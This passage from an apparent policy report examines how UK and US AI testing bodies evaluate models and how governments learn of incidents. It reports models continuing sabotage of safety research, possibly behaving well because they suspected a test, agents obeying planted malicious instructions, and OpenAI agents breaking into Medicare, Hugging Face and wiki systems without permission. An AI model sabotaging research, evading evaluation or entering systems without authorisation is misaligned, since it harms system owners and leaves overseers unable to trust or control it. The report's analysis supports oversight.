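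Both studies gave the public new information, but neither led to any known change by a developer. There was no single flaw to fix, and a company may regard a persuasive model as a good product. Legislators are the only people whom findings of this kind can influence.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has also tested whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and reported that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 did so spontaneously. But when testers placed Mythos Preview partway through a task where sabotage had already begun, it continued the sabotage about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6. AISI warned that the models might have behaved well because they suspected a test. Such testing depends on early access, which AISI had for at least one earlier model. *Investigating models for misalignment*, an AISI paper, covers a pre-release version of Opus 4.5.

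### The American evaluations

By June 2026 CAISI had published more than 40 evaluations, according to *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026). That number is probably too high, because only a handful of detailed reports became widely known. It may include evaluations that CAISI completed but never released.

The most detailed early evaluation, from September 2025, compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American models on 19 benchmarks. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted to divert them. When testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, the same model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

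These warnings were useful to any company planning to build on DeepSeek's models, and DeepSeek had not reported them. Because the models' weights are public, CAISI could test them without anyone's permission, and other researchers can repeat the tests. That matters because the government had an interest in the result. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used the report to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. CAISI published no comparably critical report on an American model in 2025, although it had found the flaws in ChatGPT Agent that summer.

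CAISI stopped publishing its reports in June 2026, but some results have still come out through a partner, the data company Scale. Scale tested about 30 models on DualChem, its set of 600 questions about chemistry work that could be harmless or dangerous depending on the purpose. The models got about half of the questions right, and the best got about 67%, according to FedScoop. Models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, and whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit.

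Developers could fix the problem identified in that last finding. Publishing such findings through a company like Scale has limits, because Scale decides what to release about models made by its own customers and by Meta, its part-owner. The center could publish the same results without that conflict of interest.

### What governments learned late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

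During those three months, the government was warning others about the same danger. On July 24 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), which is responsible for the country's cybersecurity, published a notice about OpenAI models that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share AI models. Apparently nobody at the Directorate knew that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government system the month before.

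Two other cases suggest how such a delay can happen. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not notice its agent's attacks, which went on for days, until others had contained them and alerted the FBI, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. In the other case, OpenAI kept quiet after a group of its agents took over a German wiki site earlier in the year. Unnamed employees said they had known for weeks, but Nolan (2026) reported that the company confirmed the takeover only after Reuters had published the story. It is unclear which explanation fits the Medicare breach.

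The two explanations need different remedies. A legal duty to report would deal with a company that knows about a breach and stays silent, but a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, so it also needs monitoring that an outsider has checked. Existing reporting laws might not have covered the Medicare breach. California's SB 53 defines critical safety incidents mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the breach had only minor effects. A simple rule would require a developer whose agent enters someone else's system without permission to tell the owner within a few days, however small the damage.

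UK AISI's handling of its own incident shows that this is possible. It told OpenAI about GPT-5.6 Sol's part on August 3, six days after the first alert, and told the public the next day.

Pre-deployment tests can show that a model is able to break into a system and sometimes does, but the Australian government also needed to know that one had. More testing would not have replaced a report of the break-in. Receiving reports costs far less than building a cyber range, but governments did worst at this in 2026 because it depends on what developers notice and choose to pass on.

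### Are the published successes a fair sample?

Most of these cases are public because a testing body or a company chose to publish them. A testing body that needs money has a reason to announce striking results and say little about months when it found nothing. Companies like to describe flaws they have already fixed. Counts such as the dozens of vulnerabilities credited to UK AISI are weak evidence of how good its testers are, because nobody outside knows how many flaws they missed.

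The selection can also hide successes, because some findings are classified and others stay confidential because a flaw is still dangerous or a developer insisted. UK AISI has also published some embarrassing results, admitting that its test had endangered a real software project and that its forecasts had been too low. Overall, the published record probably still makes testing bodies look more successful than they are, because they may never learn what they missed.

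Governments could estimate the number of missed flaws with a method that biologists use to count fish. Two teams test the same model without sharing results. If the first finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *c* of these are the same, then the total number of flaws is roughly:

total = a × b ÷ c

Suppose British testers find 12 flaws, American testers find 10, and four are on both lists. The estimated total is 30. Together the teams found 18, so about 12 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the easy flaws first, which increases the overlap. But a government would learn more from even a low estimate than from a list of successes. The two institutes have already worked on some of the same products, so they could start with those.

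A testing body can also reduce selective reporting by listing its planned tests before it runs them. It would later publish at least one line on each test, including those that found nothing, and note any serious flaw that someone else discovered in a model it had tested. For a secret test, the list could give only the type of danger and the date.
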